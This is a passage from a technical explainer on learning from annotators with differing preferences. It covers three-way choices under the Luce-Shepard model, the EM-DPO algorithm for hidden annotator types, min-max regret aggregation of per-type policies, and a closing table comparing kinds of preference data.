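A developer could instead show each annotator three responses and ask for the best one. According to *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, one such choice per person is enough to identify the distribution of preferences in the population when rewards are linear in known features.

Binary comparisons can't tell the divided population from the uniform one, where everyone prefers B to A by 0.104, but a three-way choice can. If people choose among B and two distinct responses that everyone rates the same as A, then under the Luce-Shepard model they pick B 41% of the time in the divided population and 36% of the time in the uniform one.

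With two nearly equal options, strong preferences in opposite directions cancel out, because the curvature of a choice probability $p$ is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$, which is zero at $p = 1/2$. With three equal options, $p = 1/3$ and the curvature is $2/27$, so the spread of preferences changes how often people pick each response.

However, a developer who only wants the average may not need three-way choices. With linear rewards, comparing responses that hardly differ keeps everyone on the nearly straight part of the logistic function, where win rates reflect the average preference. If two responses differed in the same way as A and B but by only a tenth as much, the one resembling B would win 49.5% of comparisons in the divided population, which correctly ranks it second. It would take about 43,000 comparisons to put that win rate two standard errors below one half. The rewards would also have to remain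 linear for very small differences. Three-way choices are more useful when the developer wants to know what different kinds of people prefer, but they require more reading, and people may treat two similar responses as one option, which the model assumes they don't do.

### Learning a policy for each hidden type

The same paper proposes EM-DPO, which learns a separate policy for each type of annotator without knowing who belongs to which type. It uses expectation-maximisation (EM), as follows:

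1. Choose the number of types, make a copy of the reference policy for each, and give the types equal shares.
2. For each annotator, calculate the probability of belonging to each type, given all of that annotator's choices and the current policies.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities.
4. Train each type's policy with DPO, weighting every annotator's choices by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.
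5. Repeat from step 2.

Suppose the method has already learned the two types in the divided population. An annotator who picks B once has a 97% chance of belonging to the majority. One who picks A once has a 40% chance, and one who picks A twice has a 16% chance. Several answers from the same annotator therefore make their type much clearer. The method accepts choices between two or more responses. Its main drawbacks are that it requires training one language model per type and choosing the number of types. EM can also settle on a poor grouping if it starts from a bad initial guess.

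If the deployed model can't tell which type a user belongs to, the developer needs to combine the policies. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* does this by minimising the largest regret of any type, along with a KL penalty. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy for type $k$ and $r_k$ the type's reward, which the method takes from that policy's induced reward. The regret of a shared policy $\pi$ is

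$$R_k(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[r_k]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_k],$$

the average reward that the type loses by not getting its own policy. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the types, trains a shared policy briefly with weighted DPO, and measures each type's regret. It then increases the weights of the types with the most regret and trains again.

Regret avoids the problem with maximising the reward of the worst-off type. Adding a constant to all of a type's rewards doesn't affect its regret, because both terms change by the same amount. In effect, the method measures each type's reward relative to the reward from that type's own policy.

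Minimising the largest regret also differs from maximising average reward. In the divided population without a KL penalty, the shared policy would return B 25% of the time, which gives both groups a regret of 0.75. The policy would be the same if the minority were only 1% of users, even though always returning B would then reduce the average regret to 0.03.

The weighted DPO step again pools choices from different types, so the shared policy needn't maximise the weighted average of their rewards. The paper calls this algorithm a lightweight approximation, and gives guarantees for a version that only considers affine combinations of the separate policies.

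### Comparing the options

Response times seem to be the easiest extra information to collect for short answers that people can judge in a few seconds, because each person still responds only once. For long answers, repeating questions avoids the problem of reading time, as long as people don't just repeat what they said before. The table compares what we can recover from each kind of data with an unlimited number of annotators.

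| Collected | What it recovers | Main assumptions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One binary answer per person | Win rates, and a policy with a guaranteed share of achievable utility | Utilities between 0 and 1, with limited choice sharpness | No extra data, but the ranking can be wrong |
| Two linked answers per person | The variance of choice probabilities | Independent answers | A record of which answers belong together |
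| $d$ answers to the same question | The average reward difference, with an error that shrinks exponentially in $d$ | Independent answers and a limit on preference strength | At least 8 answers per person for the right sign in the 70/30 example |
| A random number of answers to the same question | The same as above, or the exact average if there is no maximum | The same as above | About 2.3 answers on average at η = 1, but many more people |
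| One binary answer and its response time | The exact average reward difference | Drift diffusion, one shared threshold and a constant reading time | A timer, and about 1,700 votes for the right sign in the 70/30 example |
| One choice among three responses per person | The distribution of preferences | Linear rewards and Luce-Shepard choices | A third response to read, and one policy per type with EM-DPO |
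| A label from every type on every comparison | The exact target policy | Known types of equal size whose members share a reward function | Recruiting every type, and discarding contested comparisons |
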